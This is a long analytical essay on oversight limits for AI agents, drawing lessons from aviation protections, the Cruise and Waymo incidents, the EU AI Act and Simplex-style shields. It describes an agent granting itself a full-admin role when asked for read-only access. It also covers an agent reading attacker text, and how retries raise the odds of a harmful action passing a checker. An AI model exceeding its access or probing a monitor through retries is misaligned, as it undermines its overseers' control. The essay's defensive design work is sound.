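In November 2014, the crew of an Airbus A321 over Spain had much longer to act. According to an interim report by the German accident investigators, the BFU (2015), two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same value during the climb. The software normally bases its calculations on those two alone. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the software's protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute later, the software rejected the third sensor, which was working, because it disagreed with the other two. The commander levelled the aircraft by pulling back on the stick, then had to keep pulling for more than 50 minutes. The crew's handbook had no procedure for this. Eventually technicians on the ground suggested switching off one of the air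 data units. Doing so put the software into a mode without the faulty protection, and the crew could stop pulling.

The commander was lucky that pulling back on the stick worked. According to *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) from EASA, the European aviation regulator, in the worst case even holding the stick fully back can't stop such a descent. In December 2014, Airbus told pilots to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened, and EASA made the procedure compulsory the next day. This gave every crew an official way to remove the protection, although Airbus had built no single override switch. Rogers's button would not have helped here, because it raised only the limit on load and not the limit on angle of attack.

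A limit can also activate wrongly when its data are correct. *A320, Bilbao Spain, 2001* attributes a hard landing that wrecked an aircraft to a protection whose software predicted a dangerous angle of attack when the actual angle was normal. The commander tried to abandon the landing, but the aircraft hit the runway before this took effect.

Soft limits don't solve false data, because the rest of the control software also relies on sensors. In 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched up to nearly 20 degrees after its computers started using an accelerometer that had already failed. Niedermeier and Lambregts note that pilots can hardly work out the source of such a fault in flight.

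### A ditching that both sides can cite

On 15 January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit before his checklist called for it, which kept all the aircraft's protections working, including the one against stalls. The FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) records the investigators' conclusion that starting the unit early improved the outcome.

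The same protection may have made the landing harder. In the last 50 feet, the captain pulled the stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the impact. The NTSB (2025) found that the computers raised the nose less than he commanded, although the angle of attack was about 3.5 degrees below the maximum. It also found that the aircraft performed as well as it could for its weight and configuration at that moment. With a soft limit, he might have touched down more gently, or he might have stalled the aircraft just above the water.

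Nobody had taught the captain that the protection could weaken his commands, and the investigators recommended that pilots learn this. When pilots who knew what was coming later tried the ditching in a simulator, they met Airbus's touchdown targets in one of 12 attempts. This gives some support to Lauber's doubt that pilots would use an unfamiliar margin well.

### What accident rates can show

Fly-by-wire aircraft with envelope protection have a very good record. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths, none of them in a fly-by-wire aircraft. Two stall accidents in fly-by-wire aircraft followed soon afterwards, both on Airbus aircraft whose protection wasn't working because of faulty sensor data. Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of aircraft with such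 protection.

These figures can't show whether hard limits work better than soft ones. Airbus includes Boeing's 777 and 787 among its examples of protected aircraft, and the count of stall accidents includes none on either maker's fly-by-wire aircraft. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in many ways besides their limits. A direct comparison of the two makers would have to separate the effects of the limits from those of routes, training and the rest of the control software, using very few accidents.

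Simulator experiments can hold more of these things constant. Niedermeier and Lambregts review several that compared control software with and without the tendency to return to a set speed. Pilots sometimes had less work without it, but in one study they controlled their speed less well. Neither design was clearly better overall, and the experiments tested the handling of the aircraft, not whether pilots could exceed its limits. The accident record supports envelope protection in general but gives little reason to prefer a hard limit to a soft one.

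### Why an agent is not a pilot

Unlike limits on agents, aircraft limits restrict a trained person rather than the machine. Rogers wanted the pilot, who can see the mountain and is responsible for the flight, to have the last word. In the billing agent's case, his argument supports giving an override to the developer, but not to the agent, whose judgement the company wanted to limit.

Lauber's worry about inexperience applies better here. A pilot has a licence and practises emergencies in a simulator, but Lena may never have learned what a database token can do. If she gets a prompt to widen the expense agent's access, she is less prepared to decide than a pilot with an override button.

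An agent can also argue for the exception. Suppose the billing agent asks to use a production credential and says that the migration will fail without it. The developer then has to rely on the agent's explanation, which the agent perhaps wrote after reading text from an attacker. An aircraft's computers may give a pilot false information, as the Qantas crew found, but they don't argue for lifting a limit. Exception requests should therefore show the exact action and its effects from a source that the agent can't edit, and show the agent's explanation separately.

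Most companies also have more time than a pilot to decide whether to lift a limit. An aircraft can't stop in the air while somebody considers a request, but the billing agent can usually wait an hour for an administrator, so hard limits are less disruptive for agents than for aircraft. Some jobs, such as a database migration, become dangerous if they stop halfway, so somebody has to settle any exceptions to the limits before those jobs start.

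### Who should hold the exception

A company can place the power to make exceptions at different distances from the agent.

| Type of limit | Who can lift it | Example for the billing agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure with no way to grant exceptions | Nobody during the session; the company has to change the enclosure | No connection to the system that emails invoices | Unforeseen work has to wait |
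| Administrator's rule | An administrator, outside the session | No changes to customers' bank details | The administrator may become a bottleneck |
| User's rule | The developer, for a particular action | Approval for more than 100 changed rows | She may approve out of habit |

The first version of Claude Cowork, which ran entirely inside its virtual machine, belonged in the first row. Progent has rules that no task policy can override, and these belong in the second row if only an administrator can edit them.

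Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, mixes these types. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", actions that the checking model should never approve, such as sending code or secrets outside. An organisation can add its own. Hard denies apply even when a user asks for the action, but the user can still switch out of auto mode or run the command herself. The rule is therefore hard for the agent but soft for the user, which roughly fits Rogers's argument. It gives less protection when someone has deceived the user, as in the exercise where an employee had Claude send out cloud passwords. To prevent this, a company must also keep the passwords or the network connection out of the user's reach.

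The agent can also influence who decides. If the checking model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This keeps mistaken blocks from stopping all work, but it also lets an agent that keeps trying move the decision from the checker to a user who wants the job finished. For a sensitive task, it would be safer to end the session and have someone read the log.

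An agent that can assign permissions may also widen its own access. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. Giving the agent no authority to assign roles is more reliable, because it then can't grant the wrong one.

The aviation cases also suggest which limits should be hardest to lift. The protections on the Qantas and A321 flights relied on measurements and failed when those were wrong. Some of auto mode's rules have the same weakness. For example, before the agent pushes code, the checker looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted, and an error in that information could block a harmless push or permit a leak. Withholding a credential from the agent doesn't depend on a measurement or a model's judgement,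 so it is a good candidate for a rule without exceptions. If a limit does rely on judgement, someone needs to be able to correct it. As with the A321, that person may need to be an expert outside the session, and should have the procedure for correcting it before the first emergency.

Rogers's button is a good model for exceptions because each press would have raised the limit by only half a g. Suppose the expense agent has a cap of €500 and Lena's hotel bill is €620. Omar could give a single-use approval that raises the cap to €620 for that receipt and leaves it at €500 for the rest of the trip. The A321 crew had no such narrow option and had to fly on without the protection.

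### How limits wear away in use

Many users loosen their own limits. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of the rules permit far more than they appear to. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing any command that starts with an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. A developer who writes such a rule to run her tests without interruption also allows the agent to do nearly anything else her account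 can do.

The company also reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. The 62% may include people who did so only once, so the 25% is better evidence of habit. Some of those sessions may have run inside a container or virtual machine, where working without prompts is much less dangerous. Anthropic had an interest in these figures, because it published them to explain why it was replacing prompts with auto mode, but they describe what users did, and that interest doesn't make them implausible.

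The figures show how a soft limit can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it entirely. A 777 pilot who pulls past the limit has to keep pulling against a heavier control, and the limit is still there on the next flight, whereas a Claude Code user can remove a prompt permanently with one click. Each exception makes the day's work easier, and any harm appears only if something goes wrong later. This is what Saltzer's principle of psychological acceptability would predict.

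Auto mode undoes part of this by suspending rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, though they return when the user switches to another mode. Narrower rules stay in effect. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Fewer interruptions remove one motive for loosening the rules, but a user who finds the checker obstructive can still leave the mode.

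Administrators can set a default mode for the whole organisation. Garner Health did this for its 550 employees, so its protection no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. The company with the billing agent could do the same, and make each exception expire after the task. It should also have someone review repeated requests for exceptions. If developers ask every week for access to the same package site, the administrator can add that site to the sandbox's list, which is much safer than leaving them to find a way around the sandbox.

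## Choosing what the agent does when something fails

A designer has to decide what an agent does while it waits for an answer to an exception request, and what it does when its credential expires, a tool stops responding or a check flags its behaviour. The designer can choose from five responses, and the best one depends on what happens to unfinished work, to the people who rely on it, and to the whole service if many agents fail together.

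| Response | Work in progress | People who depend on it | Many agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | Stays as it is, perhaps half done | Lose the service immediately | The whole service may disappear |
| Hold and stay ready to resume | Keeps its place, along with any locks on data | Wait, often without knowing how long | Held work blocks other work |
| Continue with reduced powers | Proceeds until it needs a missing power | Keep part of the service | Part of the service survives everywhere |
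| Hand over to a person | Depends on what that person can see and do | Wait for the person | Requests form a queue |
| Finish the current job, then stop | Reaches a clean end, unless the job itself is faulty | Get this job but no new ones | Any shared fault continues in every agent |

A fail-safe system can stop in a harmless state, as a train does when it brakes to a standstill. An aircraft must keep working after a fault, so it needs spare computers and engines. Engineers call such a system fail-operational. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical systems, concludes that no single response is always safe. For example, a robot that is balancing or carrying a load may cause harm if it stops immediately.

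The billing agent can safely stop while it is reading code but not halfway through a database migration, so the company needs to choose how the agent responds to a failure at each stage of a task.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

These choices have been tested on public roads in driverless cars. When such a car can't continue its trip, its software tries to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means leaving the traffic lane and stopping. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, tried to do this while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it. The car had no one inside, and nobody was supervising it continuously. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports.

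| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman entered the crosswalk against the signal. The car kept accelerating because its software predicted that she would clear its lane. |
| −2.9 | A human driver in the next lane hit her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software stopped tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She entered the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at this moment would have avoided her. |
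| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and the software recorded a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stopped. |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over, dragging her. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to the car's video and audio. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggered a mode that gradually slows the car. |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

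The car had already stopped and should have stayed still. It moved again after a twentieth of a second because its software had misclassified running over the woman as a side impact. The car's body had partly hidden her from its laser sensors, and a mapping error contributed to the decision to move. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

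Cruise's technical investigators found no hardware or software failure. The fallback worked as designed but acted on incorrect information about its surroundings. The protections on the Qantas flight had failed in a similar way, by responding to false readings. A safe state is safe only under certain conditions, and the system has to be able to detect whether those conditions hold.

Koopman argues that the term "minimal risk condition" overstates the safety of the stop. The industry's definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not to the lowest level available. The term also describes where the car ends up, not the danger of getting there. Koopman has no doubt that the pullover made the woman's injuries much worse. At the very least, he writes, the system should locate every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car, before the car moves.

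He also recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. Cruise's staff saw the woman on the hood and heard the bumps, but the car was already pulling over by the time they connected. They connected within five seconds, so even a short wait might have let them keep the car still.

The wheel-slip check probably prevented a worse outcome, because the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check detected only that the car wasn't moving as commanded, and didn't need to recognise a person. A cap on how many rows the billing agent may change is a similarly simple check.

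The handover to people also went badly. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, knew that the car had hit and dragged someone, but Cruise's response team in San Francisco first rated the crash as minor. A clear message about the dragging reached the company's crisis channel only at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise had done so. Cruise kept the rest of its fleet on the road, although the other cars could have made the same mistake. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later.

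Koopman relies on two reports that Cruise commissioned, one of them heavily redacted, and he advises readers to assume that both favour the company. Most of the facts above count against Cruise, which makes them more credible. He can only guess why the car was so quick to move. Cruise had faced strong criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, which gave its designers a motive to clear the lane fast.

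### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Two years later, Waymo cars blocked streets while waiting for remote assistance. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars can treat an unlit light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm its choice first. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it began operating, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at intersections until somebody answered.

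City officials questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, describes them as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but Waymo told The Voice SF that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. The company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

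A rough calculation shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars share 70 assistants and each check takes one minute, so the assistants can answer 70 requests a minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute and hardly anyone waits. In a blackout, each car might need a check after every five minutes of driving. The assistants still answer only 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every

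800 / 70 ≈ 11.4 minutes

Each car spends five of those minutes driving and one being checked, so it waits for the other 5.4, possibly in an intersection. If each car requested a check only after every ten minutes of driving, the wait would fall to less than half a minute. The timings are invented, and some of the 70 assistants were probably off shift or helping cars in other cities. But the calculation shows why a system that has seemed well staffed for years can fail within an hour when requests become more frequent.

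Other parts of Waymo's response made the problem worse. Its rule was to get passengers to their destinations, so it didn't immediately cancel trips and pause the service. This version of finishing the current job and then stopping kept cars on streets where the signals were out. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Eventually Waymo directed its cars to park and returned them to their depots in waves.

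According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve stalled cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, which can cost a life, and blocked firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had told the state regulator in January that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

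Koopman blamed an "operational management failure", telling Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, also criticises the design. He wants the industry standard to set minimum requirements for the minimal risk condition, so that a car does not meet them by simply pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. He notes that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the company's system handles each car separately.

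Wang reports that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, after which cars can cross dark intersections without contacting an assistant. This should prevent the backlog, but its safety depends on how often the assistants used to correct a car's choice. The cars also have to receive the message, but according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

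The problems in the blackout don't contradict Koopman's advice to wait for a person after a collision. A wrong move after a collision may kill someone, and collisions rarely happen to many cars at once, so an assistant can usually respond quickly. A blackout affects every car in the area, and the cars could usually cross a dark signal without help. Waiting for a person suits failures that are rare, dangerous to misjudge and unlikely to happen to many cars or agents at once. If one cause can produce hundreds of requests, each car or agent needs an acceptable action to take when nobody answers.

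### Refusing an action without stopping the agent

A company with many software agents can run into the same backlog. If the billing database goes down, forty agents may report the error to one developer on call. The company can group these reports by cause and ask her a single question. It can also set a time limit, after which each agent saves its notes, gives up its credential and stops. If one agent does serious damage, the company should pause the others that share its model and instructions, much as Koopman thinks Cruise should have paused its fleet.

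Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code reduces questions to the user by letting the agent recover from a refusal on its own. When the checking model blocks an action, the software gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The software notifies the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running with no user to ask, the software ends the process instead.

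The retries are there because the checker makes mistakes. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If every such mistake ended the session, and the mistakes were independent, a task with 200 harmless actions would end early with a probability of

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If the agent can retry, it usually needs one extra attempt after a wrong refusal. On average, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to get 20 wrong refusals, so the session limit should rarely stop ordinary work.

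Retries also give an agent more chances to get a harmful action past the checker. The checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. If an agent tried something harmful three times, and each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%. This estimate is rough, because 52 cases is a small sample and a checker that has refused one attempt may well be more likely to block the next. Still, it would be reasonable to stop the agent after a single refusal if the action can't be undone.

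A company can also switch the agent to read-only operation. After an accidental error, this lets the agent help find the cause without changing anything else. Read-only operation isn't enough if the reading itself is the problem. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework proposed by IBM staff, describes a hospital agent that may read patient records but not alter them. If the agent goes from summarising one patient's record to querying the entire database, the framework halts the agent and alerts someone. If the agent may have read a planted instruction, the company should cut off its network access too.

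### Stopping halfway through a migration

Ending the process is a good default when the agent leaves nothing half done. Suppose instead that the billing agent is converting six million invoice amounts from euros to cents, so that 48 becomes 4800. It runs overnight with no user present and converts 100,000 invoices at a time, each batch in its own transaction. During the 25th batch, a malformed record causes an error. The agent tries three workarounds, the checker blocks all three, and the software ends the process.

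The database discards the unfinished batch, leaving 2.4 million invoices in cents and 3.6 million in euros. The billing program still reads every amount as euros, so in the morning it will charge some customers a hundred times what they owe.

The other responses have problems too. If the agent pauses with the transaction open, clerks may be unable to change the invoices in that batch, and the billing program will still run in the morning. In read-only mode, the agent can investigate the table but not repair it. Finishing the migration would help if the malformed record is the only problem, but if the conversion script is wrong, finishing would damage the remaining invoices too.

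A developer who takes over can't tell from the table which invoices the agent has converted. An amount of 4800 could be a converted €48 or an unconverted €4,800. If she starts a new agent at the first invoice, it will convert the first 2.4 million invoices a second time. Stopping the agent did not pause the billing program, so she should do that first.

For a table small enough to convert in seconds, the agent could do everything in one transaction, and an interruption would then undo the whole change. With six million rows, that could keep clerks waiting too long. A safer plan leaves the old amounts in place until the end:

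1. The developer adds an empty column for cents beside the euro column.
2. She changes the billing program so that it still reads euros but writes both columns whenever a clerk adds or edits an invoice.
3. The agent fills in the new column in batches, without permission to change the old one.
4. A separate script checks that every amount in cents is exactly 100 times the amount in euros.
5. The developer switches the billing program to the new column.
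6. A week or two later, she deletes the old column.

If something ends the agent's process during step 3, the billing program keeps reading correct amounts in euros. The empty cells show which amounts still need converting, so another agent can continue without converting anything twice. The check in step 4, like the wheel-slip check in the Cruise car, can catch an error without relying on the agent's understanding of what it did. Only the last step destroys information, and a person performs it. The plan takes more of the developer's time and some extra storage, but termination is now harmless whatever caused it.

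For tasks that can't be divided this way, the company needs a separate program with its own credential that can complete or reverse the work after the agent stops. Control engineers have methods for proving that such a fallback stays available.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has provisions on stopping AI systems and on fail-safe plans, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples including credit scoring, safety components in transport and software that sorts job applications. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered, but one that corrects invoices probably would not.

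The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, covers human oversight. Among other things, providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk AI system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

A button that only killed the agent during the original euro conversion would not meet that description, because the agent would halt and leave the invoices in an unsafe state. Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, so designers have to work this out for each system. The words "appropriate and proportionate" presumably leave some room for systems that have to keep operating.

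The wording on fail-safe plans is weaker. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". It names redundancy as one possible way to achieve robustness, and gives backups and fail-safe plans as examples of redundancy. A provider can therefore choose another way to make its system robust. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 75*, part of the Act's preamble, describes fail-safe plans as "mechanisms enabling the system to safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur.

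Neither article applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products a year later. Shortly before the first deadline, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law.

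The delay is partly because the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The law presumes that a system that follows the published standards meets the corresponding requirements. Until the other standards are published, providers lack this simple way to show that their stop procedure is good enough.

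Many existing systems may never have to comply, because the articles will apply to systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

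## Keeping a safe fallback within reach of a capable controller

A fallback can rescue a system only if it takes over early enough. A separate program can reverse the billing agent's migration only until the agent overwrites the old amounts. Control engineers deal with this by letting a capable but unproven controller act freely only while a simple, trusted one could still take over. The same rule would leave an agent most of its abilities and block only the actions that would make recovery by the fallback impossible.

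### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the best-known design of this kind, Simplex, in 2001. It has an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a trusted backup, and a switch that selects which of them is in control. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. A programmer has a fast program that she can't verify and a slow one that she has proved correct. She runs the fast one in its own virtual machine and lets it reorder the list, but not add, change or delete items. A checker then confirms the order in one pass. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever the fast program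 does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting.

A command to an aircraft's rudder is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell at that moment whether it is correct. Simplex therefore applies a weaker test, rejecting only commands that might take the aircraft beyond what the backup can stabilise. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup software uses control laws from the older 747, which had been flying for more than 25 years. Under its normal software, the 777 should stay within conditions the backup can handle.

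The backup can be much less capable than the advanced controller because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It should also work differently from the controller, since duplicate components can share the same design faults, a problem that *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as common in components that learn. A second copy of the same language model would therefore be a poor backup for an agent.

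Sha sets three conditions: faults in the advanced controller must not be able to corrupt the backup or the switch, the backup must run in time, and it must work despite every fault the designers have planned for. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that designers must look for anything the two controllers share, such as sensors, power or memory. PocketOS's backups failed the first condition, because the command that deleted the data also put them out of the company's reach.

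### The recoverable set and a braking car

Engineers describe the fallback's reach with a recoverable set. Let S be the safe set, meaning all the states in which nothing bad has happened. Let b be the backup policy, which determines what the fallback does in each state. The recoverable set is

R = {states s in S from which following b keeps the system in S}

The switch allows an action only if every state it could lead to lies in R. A system that starts in R then never leaves S, because each allowed action keeps it in R, and if the switch refuses an action, the backup takes over from a state where it is known to work. This holds however the advanced controller chooses its actions, even if it is badly trained or hostile. It requires the designer to know which states are safe, what the backup will do, and where each action could lead.

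Suppose an untrusted controller is driving a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. From a speed of v, it needs this distance to stop:

0.5v + v² / (2 × 5)

At 15 m/s, the stopping distance is 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m, so a state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least 30 m away. The example treats any stop short of the obstacle as safe, although a driverless car's minimal risk condition usually also involves leaving the lane. The controller chooses an action once a second, and the obstacle is now 46 m away.

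| Action for the next second | Distance left | New speed | Distance needed to stop | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 30 m | 17 m/s | 37.4 m | No |
| Keep the same speed | 31 m | 15 m/s | 30 m | Yes |
| Brake gently at 2 m/s² | 32 m | 13 m/s | 23.4 m | Yes |

Accelerating wouldn't cause a crash within the next second, but the backup could no longer prevent one afterwards. If the controller instead keeps the same speed until the car is 31 m from the obstacle, another second at that speed would leave 16 m, but the backup would need 30 m to stop. Even gentle braking for that second would leave only 17 m, and the backup would need 23.4 m. The switch refuses both, and the backup stops the car one metre short of the obstacle.

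On a wet road where the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes 7.5 + 45 = 52.5 m. At 46 m the car was therefore already too close to stop in time, but a switch that assumes a dry road would have let it continue. The designer could assume a wet road every day, but the car would then brake earlier than necessary in good weather. Missing information has the same effect as a wrong assumption. The Cruise car's software did not recognise that a woman was underneath the car, so a switch using the same information could have allowed the pullover.

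Goodall (2026) notes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that one standard way of calculating safe regions becomes exponentially harder with each added variable. With 100 possible values per variable, a car on a straight road, described by its distance and speed, has 10,000 states, while a simulated hopping robot with 11 variables has 10²². Goodall's method avoids mapping every state. Before each action, it predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the backup then took over. It allows the action only if the backup would very probably return the system to a region where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely.

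### Shields and learned fallbacks

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and some of the errors can be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. A program computes the shield from written safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. It finds all the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does next, and the shield keeps the agent within them.

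One example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, it would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and break the rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid mazes, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it learned faster and never crashed. In the submarine game, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance. Shielding did little or no harm to performance in these tests, but the safety rules were simple and the researchers had a suitable model for each task. They call the need for such a model the method's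 main downside, and argue that this need is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

The researchers also keep the shield on after training. If the shield replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, the agent may never learn to avoid proposing unsafe actions. Going months without damage isn't a good reason for a company to remove its agent's gate, because the gate may have prevented the damage.

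In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained the fallback itself, using one policy to do a task and another to return everything to the starting position. Before each action, the program estimated how well the reset policy could recover afterwards, and if the estimate was too low, the reset policy took over. In simulation, an arm pushing a puck needed half as many manual resets as with ordinary training, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward.

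With this method, an agent has to experience a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid that state. A company can't let its agent destroy production databases so that it learns not to. Eysenbach and colleagues also point out that their method counts all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) reduced the need for dangerous practice by collecting examples of violations beforehand, under human control. Their program learned from these examples to estimate the risk of each action, and a recovery policy took over when the risk was too high. Their method's ratio of completed tasks to violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and three times better on a real surgical research robot that had to avoid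 obstacles.

Violations still happened, and in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when they did. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the system could call a person at that point instead. But the fallback failed even though the program had detected the danger, so a person might also have been called too late.

### Newer results and the limits of a weak backup

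Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, criticise Recovery RL for estimating the risk of the combined system carrying on as before. They argue that it should estimate the risk of handing over to the backup, because the wrong measure can trigger unnecessary interventions. Their own method does this, and they prove a limit on the risk over the whole run. The designer chooses a total risk and divides it among the steps. With a total of 5% and 1,000 steps, each step may add 0.005%, and the chance of any violation can't exceed 5%.

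In small simulated environments, RECREG met its safety target in almost every case, and most of the misses came in the larger of these environments. When the agent has to learn how its environment behaves, one version of the guarantee requires it to try every action in every state many times, and the number of trials per action grows with the number of states. An agent working with a company's email and databases could never do this.

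Goodall's method had no safety violations by the end of training in any of ten simulated control tasks, though some occurred early on, while its predictions were still poor. In one task, a cart had to reach a target speed while balancing a pole. The shielded agent earned an average reward of 30.7. Two methods without a strict shield earned 152 and 171, but their probabilities of staying safe were only 98% and 81%. In the hopping robot task, the backup intervened at every step, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward.

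The backup could keep the robot balanced but was too weak to allow any hopping, so the design simply restricted what the robot could do. Similarly, a company can let its agent do more if its restore procedure can reliably repair more damage.

All these designs assume that the system starts in a recoverable state. A half-converted billing table or a power grid with overloaded lines may start outside the safe set. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied which actions a gate should allow from such a state. The language model Qwen3-14B proposed actions to repair a simulated power grid, and a separate program first tried each one on a copy of the simulator. They compared several rules for allowing actions in 21 runs of three scenarios, then in 120 runs of all 24.

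| Rule for allowing an action | Recovered, 21 runs | Recovered, 120 runs |
|---|---|---|
| It must remove every overload at once | 0 | 0 |
| Total overload may rise by at most 5% | 9 | 96 |
| It must not overload any new line | 20 | 113 |
| It must not overload any new line or make any overload more than about 5% worse | 21 | 120 |

Requiring a single action to complete the repair blocked every useful first step. Checking only the total overload allowed harmful actions, such as one that changes two overloads from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1, which lowers the total but nearly doubles one of them. A gate for the billing table that checked only the total error could likewise approve a change that makes one customer's bill much worse. Even the best rule lets an overload grow by 5% at each step, so after eight steps it can be 1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48 times as large.

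Zhou and colleagues chose scenarios that a planning program had shown to be repairable, so the perfect score doesn't mean the gate can rescue any grid. Their check took at most 30 milliseconds, but it relied on a simulator that predicted the result of each action exactly.

### What carries over to language-model agents

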